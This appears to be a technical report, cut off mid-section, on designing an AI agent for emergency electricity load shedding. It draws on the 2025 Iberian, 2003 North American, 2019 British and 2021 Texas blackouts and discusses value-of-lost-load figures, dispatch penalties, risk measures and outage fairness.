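During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding worked as designed, but the grid still collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the official investigation. A 49-member panel under ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by overvoltage.

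Too much voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage there rises past a set value. Plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, measured in megavars (MVAr). When a relay disconnects a plant that was doing this, the voltage rises at neighboring plants, and their relays may disconnect them too. An overvoltage cascade is a chain of such disconnections.

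The trouble began with oscillations in power and voltage across the grid. Between 12:03 and 12:22 pm, operators in Spain and France followed a set protocol to calm them. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected transmission lines and switched a direct-current link with France to a constant flow. These steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. Operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

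Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express the relation as

Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

where P is the plant's output in megawatts and Q is the reactive power it absorbs in megavars. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about 0.2 × P. When large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute, the grid therefore lost around 100 MVAr of absorption just as its voltage was climbing.

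At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected. It had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, which was within limits, but the relay measured the voltage on the other side, which was too high. About 19 seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and then 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later they had collapsed.

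The loss of so much generation was also lowering the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe, and this activated the automatic defenses. Relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and industrial and other customers starting at 49 Hz, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid.

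Cutting load helps the frequency but tends to raise the voltage. A transmission line both absorbs and produces reactive power, and in simplified form its net absorption is

X × I² − B × V²

where I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are fixed properties of the line. When relays disconnect customers, less current flows. If the current halves, the first term falls to a quarter, while the second does not fall at all. A lightly loaded line can thus become a net source of reactive power and push the voltage up. The customers' own equipment also stops absorbing reactive power when it loses supply.

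Parties with opposing interests agree that load shedding can raise voltage. Red Eléctrica, which blames power plants for failing to control voltage, lists load shedding among the events that raised it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, says that under-frequency load shedding can worsen overvoltage. The Spanish government's inquiry reached a similar view, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Load shedding began after more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation had already been lost, so it did not start the collapse, and leaving every customer connected would probably not have saved the system.

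A hard limit against shedding load when voltage is high would not have been a good rule either, because the frequency was also heading toward collapse. An agent needs to predict how each cut will affect voltage, frequency and line flows together. It should prefer cuts that raise voltage the least, and combine them with reactors or other equipment that can lower it. It also needs to know which feeders have so much rooftop solar that they are supplying the grid, because disconnecting one of them removes generation. The panel recommended that load-shedding schemes account for this.

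Operators had set the direct-current link to a constant flow to calm the oscillations, and it kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while Spain was severely short of power. An agent that changes a setting for a temporary reason should record the reason and check regularly whether it still holds.

An agent that had to wait for approval could not have acted in the last half-minute, and a language model would probably have been too slow even without that wait. An agent would have had more scope to help in the preceding half hour. Operators saw that they needed more voltage control and asked for a gas plant to start, but the plant needed an hour and a half. They had also made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI notes that rapid switching can outpace analysis tools that run every five or ten minutes. An agent could have tracked how each step taken to damp the oscillations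 reduced the voltage margin.

Albustami and Taha have built a check that calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay for each possible event and predicts which relays would trip. In simulations that included a 2,000-bus grid reproducing the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' time window. It also identifies plants it has too little data to assess. That information would have mattered in Spain, where many plants' relay settings did not match the requirements and operators had little or no view of small solar installations.

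### North-eastern America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout is the standard example of automation that fails without anyone noticing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 pm. The software was meant to alert operators when a line disconnected or a measurement left its normal range. The screens stayed on, so operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

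Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighboring utilities and power plants telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing on their screens to match and discounted the calls. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. At MISO, then FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for the grid-monitoring software to fix an error and had forgotten to switch it back on.

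The Task Force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected just before 4:06. They cut nothing because they did not know they were in an emergency. A relay meant to detect short circuits disconnected the line when it measured high current and low voltage, although there was no short circuit. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

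The 2003 blackout still influences decisions about load shedding. A Duke executive told North Carolina's regulator that the 2022 cuts were meant to prevent a repeat, according to Floodlight's *US utility firms spent big preparing power grid for storms*. Two requirements for an agent follow from the 2003 blackout. A separate system has to raise an alarm when the agent or its data stops updating, because a stalled agent looks the same on a screen as one with nothing to report. The agent should also tell operators the latest time at which shedding load would still work, and keep that time in view while it looks for alternatives.

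Under that second requirement, if the agent's estimate of the deadline is too cautious, operators will cut customers off when a better option was ten minutes away. In 2003, a cut of 1,500 MW would have looked like a serious mistake to anyone who did not know what it had prevented. An agent will face the same difficulty, so it should save the simulation behind each warning for investigators to examine later.

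### Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's relays stopped a collapse, but they cut off customers whose supply mattered to many other people. At 4:52 pm lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The grid should have withstood this, but a large offshore wind farm and a gas plant both lost output almost at once, and many small generators disconnected themselves. The combined loss exceeded the system operator's reserves. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected about 5% of demand. More than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

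The system operator and the regulator, Ofgem, both investigated. Newcastle Airport was on one of the circuits that the relays disconnected. These relays sit at large substations and cannot switch one customer separately from its neighbors, so sparing the airport would have required choosing different circuits beforehand.

The worst disruption came when dozens of trains in and around London shut down because their own software reacted to the low frequency. Drivers could restart some, but others had to wait for a technician, and thousands of passengers were stranded. A critical-load list would not have prevented this, because the trains never lost their supply. An agent that assumes connected customers are unharmed would miss such effects, so its designers need to ask important customers what their equipment does at abnormal frequency and voltage.

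Some people also acted too early. Ofgem found that two local networks had begun reconnecting customers before the system operator told them to, which could have endangered the recovery. Their owner agreed to pay £1.5 million, and the companies responsible for the wind farm and the gas plant paid £4.5 million each. An agent that controls only a local network should therefore wait for the system operator's permission before it restores supply, even if its own network looks normal, because the grid may not yet have enough reserve to carry the returning customers.

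### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, load shedding reduced the supply of fuel that power plants needed to end the shortage. Extreme cold raised demand and froze equipment at power plants and gas wells. In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have begun to disconnect more generators. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to cut load, and the cuts peaked at 20,000 MW.

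This kept the grid running, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages. But after they set aside the feeders with critical loads and those reserved for under-frequency relays, many had too few left to rotate, so the same neighborhoods stayed without power.

The joint report by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC (2021) found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it examined had not been identified to utilities as critical loads. Utilities therefore cut power to some wells, compressors and processing plants, which further reduced gas deliveries to power plants. Freezing reduced gas production more than the power cuts did, but the cuts worsened the electricity shortage they were supposed to relieve.

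The effect of cutting a feeder in these conditions is

net relief = demand cut − generation lost as a result

Suppose a utility cuts a feeder with 10 MW of demand, and the feeder supplies a compressor that delivers gas to a 100 MW power plant. Once the plant runs out of gas, the shortage is 90 MW worse than before the cut. Gas already in the pipeline could delay this loss for hours. If a learning agent's training episodes end after one hour, it receives the full reward for the cut with no penalty for the lost generation.

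An agent needs a list of critical gas facilities, but such a list depends on companies registering their sites, and many in Texas had not. The agent should therefore also watch for signs that the list is incomplete, such as gas pressure falling soon after a group of feeders is switched off, and alert the operator when it finds one. It should not protect every site that could conceivably matter, because each protected feeder leaves fewer to share the outages.

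### What carries over to a learning agent

An autonomous agent would depend on data, lists and other software just as much as earlier automation did. A better decision method would not have alerted FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had failed, or added an unregistered compressor to a Texas utility's list. The physics would also be the same, so any agent that cuts load in response to falling frequency will also raise the voltage.

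Automation that follows rigid rules is less comparable to an agent. A relay set to act at 49 Hz does so whatever the voltage is, while an agent can observe that the first load cut made matters worse and try something else. This is an advantage if the agent has met similar conditions in training or can simulate them quickly enough. Otherwise, it may fail as Duke's forecasting models did.

An agent can also fail in ways that these systems could not. Duke's tool stopped responding, which operators could see, and engineers later found a software fault they could patch. A learned policy could keep issuing plausible but wrong instructions, and engineers might find no single line of code to correct. So an agent that passed every test drawn from these five incidents would still need tests for failures specific to learned policies.

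| Incident | What went wrong | Requirement for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, 2022 | The tool cut customers off and could not restore them | Before opening a feeder, confirm that staff can close it without the agent; keep the record of open feeders outside the agent |
| Duke, 2022 | An update broke links with other software, and no test had matched the real scale | After any change to connected software, lose the authority to act until it passes a test at full emergency scale |
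| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Load shedding responded to frequency while voltage was rising | Predict the effect of each cut on voltage, frequency and line flows together |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | A temporary setting kept power flowing out during a shortage | Record the reason for every temporary setting and check whether it still holds |
| North-eastern America, 2003 | Alarms failed silently, and operators shed no load | Have a separate system detect stalled software or old data; show the latest time at which shedding load would work |
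| Britain, 2019 | Relays cut off an airport, and some networks restored supply too early | Check critical loads against the current feeder layout; restore only with the system operator's permission |
| Texas, 2021 | Power cuts reduced the gas supply to power plants | Count generation lost because of a cut, including losses that come hours later |

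## Rank what to protect and price what is lost

In a bad hour, an emergency agent must pay for very expensive generation, run a line above its limit, cut customers off, or do some combination of these. Dispatch software puts a price on each option and searches for the cheapest combination. An agent can do the same or call existing software to do it. Either way, the prices determine who loses power, so the designer has to know where they come from and how they interact.

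### The dispatch problem as a formula

For a single dispatch interval, the problem is to choose generation and load shedding so as to

minimize h × (Σᵢ cᵢPᵢ + Σᵢ VᵢSᵢ + Σₖ Mₖzₖ)

Σ means a sum over every location i on the grid or every line k. The three sums are the cost of generation, the cost of lost supply and the penalties for breaking limits.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| h | Length of the interval | hours |
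| cᵢ, Pᵢ | Cost and amount of generation at location i | $/MWh, MW |
| Vᵢ, Sᵢ | Value of lost load and amount of demand cut at location i | $/MWh, MW |
| Mₖ, zₖ | Penalty price for line k and the amount by which its flow exceeds the limit | $/MWh, MW |
| Dᵢ | Demand at location i if nobody there were cut off | MW |
| fₖ, Fₖ | Flow on line k and its limit | MW |
| bₖ | How readily line k carries power | MW per radian |
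| θᵢ | Phase angle: how far the voltage cycle at location i runs ahead of a reference point | radians |

The solution also has to obey the physics of the network and the limits of the equipment:

- At every location, Pᵢ − (Dᵢ − Sᵢ) equals the net power leaving on its lines.
- On every line k from location i to location j, fₖ = bₖ × (θᵢ − θⱼ).
- On every line, the flow in either direction is at most Fₖ + zₖ, and zₖ is never negative.
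- Pᵢ stays within the range of the generators at i, and Sᵢ stays between zero and the largest cut permitted there.

Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, use a similar formula. They cap the share of demand that the software may cut at each location, which protects critical loads. They also weight load shedding so heavily that reducing it always takes priority over reducing the cost of generation.

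A real dispatch program sums its objective over many intervals, because a battery that discharges now will be empty later. To respect the N-1 criterion, it also repeats the line equations for each contingency the grid has to survive. The flow equation above is an approximation that ignores voltage and reactive power, so an agent that relied on it alone could not have foreseen the overvoltage in Spain. The agent would have to check its plan against a model that includes both before acting.

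### What a lost megawatt-hour costs

Researchers have to estimate the value of lost load because customers hardly ever buy an hour of uninterrupted supply on its own. They can ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, observe spending on backup power, divide economic output by electricity use, or collect the costs of real outages.

The consulting firm Brattle took the survey route for ERCOT in spring 2024. According to Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), each respondent considered eight imaginary outages that differed in season, time, length and advance warning. Households chose whether they would buy protection against each one, and businesses estimated their losses. Brattle then calculated

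value of lost load = cost of the outage ÷ energy the customer would have used

and weighted each class of customer by its share of demand. For a one-hour outage on a weekday afternoon without warning, the result was $35,685 per MWh. The Texas regulator adopted this figure in August 2024 for planning studies, Utility Dive reported.

MISO applied a statistical model of earlier US surveys to its own region. Its results, presented in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts* (Hansen, 2024), are close to the Texas average for a one-hour outage, but not for longer outages or individual classes. The table shows both sets of estimates in dollars per MWh.

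| Customers | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, households | 3,964 | 2,039 | 1,407 |
| Texas, small businesses | 666,907 | 253,454 | 195,591 |
| Texas, medium and large businesses | 22,721 | 8,064 | 6,507 |
| Texas, all | 35,685 | 13,340 | 10,435 |
| MISO, households | 4,337 | 1,477 | 1,013 |
| MISO, small businesses | 80,965 | 37,006 | 33,271 |
| MISO, large businesses | 29,472 | 18,194 | 21,859 |
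| MISO, all | 36,889 | 18,342 | 18,309 |

The figure for small businesses in Texas is so high because these customers use very little electricity. Brattle found that their losses per outage were moderate, but dividing those losses by so little energy gives a very high value per megawatt-hour. An agent that took the Texas figures literally would protect a feeder full of small shops even if that meant cutting off about 170 times as much household demand.

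Brattle's overall average is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. Only 1.2% of the businesses invited completed the survey, and just 36 of those were large, so Brattle had to add responses from another study. Leaving out customers connected directly to the transmission system, whom utilities rarely cut off, raises the average to $61,394. But utilities often cut residential feeders first, and the figure for households is about $4,000. A designer could therefore defend almost any number between $4,000 and $61,000 for a one-hour outage in Texas, depending on whose supply the agent is likely to cut.

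Software that minimized the total cost of an outage would keep the same households disconnected and never rotate the outage, because the value of each lost megawatt-hour falls as a household's outage goes on. With the Texas figures, a household drawing a steady 1 kilowatt loses about $8.16 over four hours and $11.26 over eight. Keeping it disconnected for the second four hours therefore costs $3.10, while reconnecting it and disconnecting another household for those hours costs $8.16.

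Part of this fall is real, since the first minutes of an outage can ruin a production run or erase an unsaved document. But surveys are poor at measuring the harm of long outages. Brattle warns against directly using its own estimates for one-day and three-day outages to plan for them. *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), from the British network company Electricity North West, starts with the value of lost load and adds harms to households that this value omits. An agent should do something similar, with a cost per customer that rises steeply after the first few hours.

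Britain's average value of lost load has barely changed in over a decade. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* puts it at £23,271 per MWh, against £23,575 (in 2025 prices) in the 2011 study that the industry has mostly used. This is partly a coincidence. Customers now value avoiding a short interruption less, perhaps because more of their devices run on batteries, but they also use less electricity, so the value per MWh has stayed about the same.

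NERA also found that British customers care more about avoiding power cuts in winter than in summer, but they use so much more electricity in winter that the value per megawatt-hour is lower. An agent that used this measure to compare a winter cut with a summer one would rank them in the wrong order. Brattle found no substantive difference between the seasons in Texas. NERA suggests that the industry might stop quoting the value per megawatt-hour altogether. New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, had already rejected a single figure as inappropriate in its *Investigation into the Value of Lost Load in New Zealand* (2013).

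A better input for an agent is a table of costs per outage, by customer type, duration and amount of warning. The software can convert these costs to dollars per megawatt-hour for each feeder and interval. Poorer households tend to state lower values for avoiding an outage because they can afford to pay less, so how strongly the agent should favor customers with high values is partly a question of fairness.

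### A market price is not a measure of harm

Grid operators also use the value of lost load to set electricity prices, and these administrative values serve other purposes. MISO's was $3,500 per MWh from its 2007 proposal until 2025. It was a weighted average of the median for households, $1,470, and the median for small service businesses, $15,250:

0.85 × $1,470 + 0.15 × $15,250 ≈ $3,500

In April 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed MISO to raise its value of lost load to $10,000 per megawatt-hour by early fall, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* (2025). Hansen calls $10,000 a low-end estimate of the harm. The estimate assumes that utilities will mostly cut power to households, along with some businesses. For pricing reserves, MISO proposed a separate value of $35,000, which it would multiply by the probability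 that falling reserves lead to load shedding. MISO thus proposed two values for the same lost megawatt-hour, each for a sensible reason.

MISO's plan also included "circuit breakers" that would lower the $10,000 to $5,000 after four hours of load shedding, and to $2,000 if the emergency went on for days. This limits the financial losses of companies that have to buy power at the emergency price. But an agent that took its V from the market would give less weight to customers the longer they had been without power. The designer should therefore keep the agent's value of lost load separate from any price cap, even where both have the same name.

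### What dispatch software already sacrifices first

When limits conflict, a program with no way to choose between them would return no answer, and AEMO's *Dispatch information*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator, calls such a failure unacceptable. AEMO therefore attaches a penalty to every limit, so that the program finds the next-best solution. The cost of breaking a limit is

penalty factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation

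AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) is in effect a public ranking of which limits would be broken first on the Australian grid. Each factor is a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price that the market allows. Nearly all the factors are above 1, so the program uses every available generator, however expensive, before it breaks a limit. The table shows some of the entries, starting with the limits that the program breaks first.

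| Limit or requirement | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Reserves for raising frequency, five kinds | 4 to 10 each |
| Line loading, allowing for the next failure | 30 |
| Voltage and other stability, allowing for the next failure | 35 |
| Supply to customers in a region | 150 |
| Limits of the satisfactory operating state, including plant safety | 360 |
| AEMO's own security instruction to a generator | 755 |
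| How fast a generator can change its output | 1,155 |

Most entries near the top of the scale are things that software cannot change. If the program broke a generator's ramp limit, the plant could not follow its instruction. In September 2025, AEMO added a penalty for periods of very low demand. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces the market notice, which does not mention any change to the factor for load shedding.

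Under this ranking, the program would leave the grid unable to survive the next failure rather than cut off customers. MISO's operators did the opposite in New Orleans. The two choices are compatible because the Australian program decides only the next five minutes, and AEMO notes that lines can usually tolerate a thermal overload for much longer than that. People decide what to do if the problem persists. An agent that did both jobs with the same penalties could make the same choice every five minutes, postponing the cut until the failure came. It would need a penalty for leaving the grid vulnerable that rises as the permitted time runs out.

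AEMO also has to prevent several small violations from outweighing a large one. The penalties for the five kinds of frequency reserve add up to 37. If four generators each fell 1 MW short on all five, the total penalty would be 4 × 37 = 148, just below the 150 for cutting 1 MW of customer demand. With a fifth generator the total would be 185, and cutting demand would carry the smaller penalty. AEMO judged that allowing for four generators was enough. An agent that controls thousands of batteries would easily exceed such a limit, so its designer has to check the largest total that small violations could plausibly reach, as well as compare each pair of penalties.

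MISO sets penalties for overloaded lines with a curve that operators can raise. Milton describes how they did so on 16 September 2025, when the loss of a 500 kV transmission element pushed two other parts of the southern grid over their limits. To avoid shedding load, operators raised the top of the curve to $8,000 per MWh for both limits, started 700 MW of generation and moved two units into their emergency ranges. They also set the output of a nuclear plant and three other large units by hand, because changing a unit's output could reduce one overload while worsening the other. The manual instructions stayed in place long after the element had returned to service and led to almost $800,000 in compensation payments. Milton thinks better penalty curves would have allowed the software to manage both limits at lower cost.

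Even a well-chosen penalty cannot correct a wrong limit. On 9 October 2025, MISO's software turned down 6,000 MW of wind generation in one hour because of an error in the limits MISO used to relieve lines in coordination with its neighbors. An agent should compare each limit with an independent source before it makes large sacrifices to stay within that limit.

### When the penalty is too low

Suppose a line is 1 MW over its limit and the only useful place to cut demand has a shift factor of 0.25, so removing the overload takes a cut of 4 MW. If lost load costs $10,000 per MWh, the cut costs $40,000 an hour, ignoring the fuel saved. With a penalty price of $30,000, overloading the line is cheaper, so the software overloads it. In general, it protects the line only if

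penalty price > value of lost load ÷ shift factor

The required penalty therefore depends on where the customers are. At a shift factor of 0.5, $20,000 is enough, while at 0.1 it takes $100,000. The threshold also rises with the value of lost load. Replacing $10,000 with the Texas figure of $35,685 would make the grid less safe if the designer left the penalty at $50,000, even though the change seems humane. At a shift factor of 0.25, the threshold would rise to almost $143,000, and software that had protected the line would start to overload it.

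By the same arithmetic, MISO's $8,000 penalty could not justify cutting demand valued at $10,000, even at a shift factor of 1. It can still justify moving generation. At a shift factor of 0.25, the software would accept up to $2,000 per MWh in extra cost to replace a badly placed generator with a better placed one. This makes sense if people decide when to shed load, but an agent given both the penalty and the authority to shed load would tolerate the overload rather than cut demand.

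The test for this error is simple enough to run whenever a price changes. For each line, the designer takes the smallest shift factor at which the agent should still shed load to protect the line, calculates the threshold from it, and compares that threshold with the penalty. Below that shift factor, shedding load costs too much for the relief it brings, and the agent should report that it has no acceptable remedy.

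### Weights or a strict order

A strict priority order avoids the need to tune penalties against each other. The software first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limit. It then holds that violation at its minimum while minimizing the next most important one, and so on, with the cost of generation last. No shortfall in reserves, however large, can then outweigh a customer's supply, and changing the value of lost load cannot reverse the ranking.

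The drawback is that the order holds even when the gain is trivial. Suppose line limits rank above supply, a line is 1 MW over its limit, and the only available cut has a shift factor of 0.02. The software would disconnect 50 MW of customers, perhaps 10,000 homes, to remove an overload smaller than the error in most measurements. With a weighted sum, it would leave them connected if the penalty for the overload were $100,000, because disconnecting them would cost $500,000. A tolerance, such as ignoring the first 1% of an overload, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

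Very large weights imitate a strict order in a single calculation, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula, but weights that are too large cause numerical trouble. If one penalty is a billion times the price of fuel, rounding may erase real differences in fuel cost.

Most emergency agents will probably need both a ranking and prices. The designer can put a few categories in strict order, such as the safety of people and equipment, then preventing a collapse, then critical loads, then everyone else. Within each category, where trade-offs are acceptable, the agent can use prices to choose. This keeps the number of prices small enough for officials to review and forces the designer to say openly which trade-offs are not allowed.

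### When to cut

The calculation so far assumes that the harm of each action is certain. In an emergency, the agent more often has to choose between a certain small outage now and a possible large one later.

Suppose it can shed 500 MW for three hours. At $10,000 per MWh, the 1,500 MWh of lost supply cost $15 million. If it does nothing, the grid may collapse, cutting off 10,000 MW for 12 hours. That is 120,000 MWh, or $1.2 billion. Shedding load pays if it reduces the probability of collapse by more than

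$15 million ÷ $1.2 billion = 1.25%

The value of lost load cancels out of this result as long as it is the same for both outages, so doubling it to $20,000 leaves the break-even probability at 1.25%. That probability depends on how the two outages compare. It rises to 12.5% if the collapse would cut off only 1,000 MW, the size at which a cascade counts as most serious under MISO's procedure.

The values will seldom be equal, though. If the agent cuts only households, the planned outage costs about $2.2 million at MISO's four-hour figure of $1,477. A collapse affects everyone, so it costs $2.2 billion at MISO's 12-hour average of $18,342, and the break-even probability falls to 0.1%. An agent with these values would shed load far more readily, because its designer assumed that households would bear the cost.

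Underestimating the probability of a collapse can cost far more than overestimating it. If the agent sheds load when there is no risk, it wastes $15 million. If it holds back because it puts the risk at 1% when it is really 10%, the expected loss is $120 million minus the $15 million saved, or $105 million. This is a reason to take special care to avoid underestimates, but not to inflate every estimate, because false alarms are likely to be much more frequent than collapses.

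Running more simulations makes the estimated risk of collapse more precise but doesn't correct errors in the grid model. If about 12 of 1,000 simulated futures end in collapse, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.35 percentage points from chance alone. Where models disagree, the agent should average their probabilities, weighted by how credible each model is. In New Orleans, Entergy's model showed no need to cut anyone off, while MISO's study showed that cuts were needed. If one model put the risk at zero and another put it at 6%, and the agent gave the second a weight of one quarter, the average would be 1.5%. That would be enough to justify shedding load, even though the more credible model showed no danger.

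The break-even point also conflicts with the N-1 criterion, which applies regardless of how likely a failure is. Suppose losing one particular line would cause the collapse, and that line fails once a year on average. The chance of it failing in a given three hours is about 0.03%. An agent that minimized expected cost would leave everyone connected unless the line failed at least about once every ten days.

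The stricter rule has good reasons behind it. Failures are much more likely than average in a storm or when lines are hot and heavily loaded, and operators cannot measure the probability in half an hour. Surveys of ordinary outages also miss some of the harm a collapse does. But an agent given both the N-1 criterion and the break-even calculation has conflicting instructions. Under present rules, the safest arrangement is for the agent to use the N-1 criterion to decide whether to act and the prices to decide how.

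Waiting is a third option, and MISO chose it for twenty minutes on 25 May. Let q be the probability that the search finds a way to avoid the cut, and r the added risk of collapse while it goes on. Waiting saves q × $15 million on average and costs about r × $1.2 billion, so it pays if

r < 1.25% × q

With a 40% chance of finding an alternative, the agent can accept an added risk of 0.5%. It should recalculate as the search continues, because q usually falls with each failed attempt while r keeps growing.

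### Giving extra weight to the worst cases

Minimizing expected cost treats a certain loss of $15 million as equal to a 1.25% chance of losing $1.2 billion. Many officials would rather accept the certain loss. Two standard measures from finance reflect this caution. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

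Applied to the example, they give very different answers. The table assumes that shedding load removes the risk of collapse entirely.

| What the agent minimizes | Shed load if the risk of collapse exceeds |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.25% |
| Value at risk, 95% level | 5% |
| Value at risk, 99% level | 1% |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% level | 0.0625% |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% level | 0.0125% |

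Value at risk is unsuitable here. With a 4% chance of collapse, the loss is zero in 96% of cases, so value at risk at the 95% level is zero and the agent does nothing. The measure would still be zero if the collapse were ten times as large.

Conditional value at risk does count the collapse, but in this example it has the same effect as multiplying the collapse's cost by 20. At a risk just above 0.0625%, the agent would shed load about 1,600 times for each collapse it prevented. Those cuts would cost $24 billion to avoid a loss of $1.2 billion. A mixture of nine parts expected cost and one part conditional value at risk at the 95% level gives a threshold of 0.43%, which is easier to defend. A simpler way to be cautious is to multiply only the cost of a collapse by a stated factor, such as 3, which an official can argue about more easily than a confidence level.

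Zhou and colleagues instead use conditional value at risk to decide how much demand to plan for. For each location, they take the average of the highest demand forecasts rather than the central forecast, because a cut that is too small may fail to restore the balance between supply and demand. This is reasonable for a single area, but across a large grid it overstates total demand, since demand rarely peaks everywhere at once. The agent would then cut off more customers than necessary.

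### How Texas prices fell while the lights were out

During the Texas emergency of February 2021, electricity prices fell at times while millions of people had no power, because ERCOT's dispatch software did not count the demand that operators had cut. The software set prices by matching generation to measured demand, then added an amount that rose as reserves ran low. Load shedding removed thousands of megawatts from measured demand, so cheaper generation could meet what remained, and calculated reserves rose. Both changes lowered prices, at times to about $1,200 per MWh, far below the cap of $9,000.

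On 15 February the Public Utility Commission of Texas ordered ERCOT to correct this. It reasoned that scarcity is greatest when customers are being cut off, so the price should be highest then too. ERCOT then held prices at $9,000. It ended load shedding just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at that level until 9 am on 19 February, about 33 hours later.

Those last 33 hours caused a long dispute. Potomac Economics, which also monitors the Texas market, argued that the reason for the order had ended with the load shedding. It first estimated the extra charges at $16 billion and recommended recalculating the prices. ERCOT's defenders replied that the grid was still fragile and that high prices kept generators running and kept large users from returning too soon. The commission declined to change the prices. In 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the commission had exceeded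 its authority, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2024. Texas has since lowered the cap, and ERCOT (2025) assumed a cap of $5,000 in a study of possible market changes.

Other grid operators have had related difficulties pricing lost load. Milton reports that when MISO shed 27 MW on 2 April 2025, it tried and failed to set the price at the value of lost load. In Britain, the rules for settling the accounts of companies whose supply and demand do not match price a disconnection at £6,000 per MWh, about a quarter of NERA's estimate. The automatic cuts of 9 August 2019 did not produce that price, and Cornwall Insight thought they should not have.

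An agent could make the Texas mistake with customers' supply as well as with prices. In the formula, D is what customers would use if they were all connected. Suppose D is 70,000 MW and operators have cut off 20,000 MW of it. An agent that relies on meters for demand measures 50,000 MW, matches it with generation and calculates that S is zero. It then has no reason to start another plant or reconnect anyone. To avoid this, the agent has to add the estimated demand on every disconnected feeder, and raise that estimate as homes get colder and would draw more power when reconnected.

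The objective also has to define when the emergency ends. In Texas, the last order to shed load and the return to normal operation were more than a day apart, and billions of dollars depended on which one counted as the end. The same ambiguity would affect how long an agent keeps its emergency powers and how hard it works to restore supply. The emergency penalties on the network should apply until an operator declares that reserves have recovered, even if every customer has power again before then.

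## Share the outages fairly

Putting a price on lost supply lets the agent compare the total cost of different plans, but it doesn't determine who should go without power. An agent that can shed load therefore also needs a rule for sharing outages. Several reasonable rules exist, and they lead to different people losing power.

### Who lost power in Texas

The Texas outages of February 2021 are the best-studied example of how unevenly planned rotating outages can affect customers. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that utilities meant to cut customers off for about 45 minutes at a time, but some went without power for days. Researchers had no detailed outage records to identify these customers, so most inferred the outages from other data.

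*Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2021) used mobile phone activity to estimate the outages in Harris County, which includes Houston. When a neighborhood loses power, routers stop working, phone batteries run down and some residents leave, so activity drops below its January level. The 106 hardest-hit census tracts, out of 786 in the county, had a median income of $40,853, compared with $56,429 countywide. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents were also hit harder.

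In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah's team (2023) compared satellite images of the whole state on four nights of the storm with images from the previous 13 months to find places that had become unusually dark. About 18% to 19% of people lost power in predominantly white areas, compared with 33% in areas with the largest minority populations. This gap is large, but much smaller than in the team's earlier estimate, publicized by UMass Amherst, of 11% and 47%.

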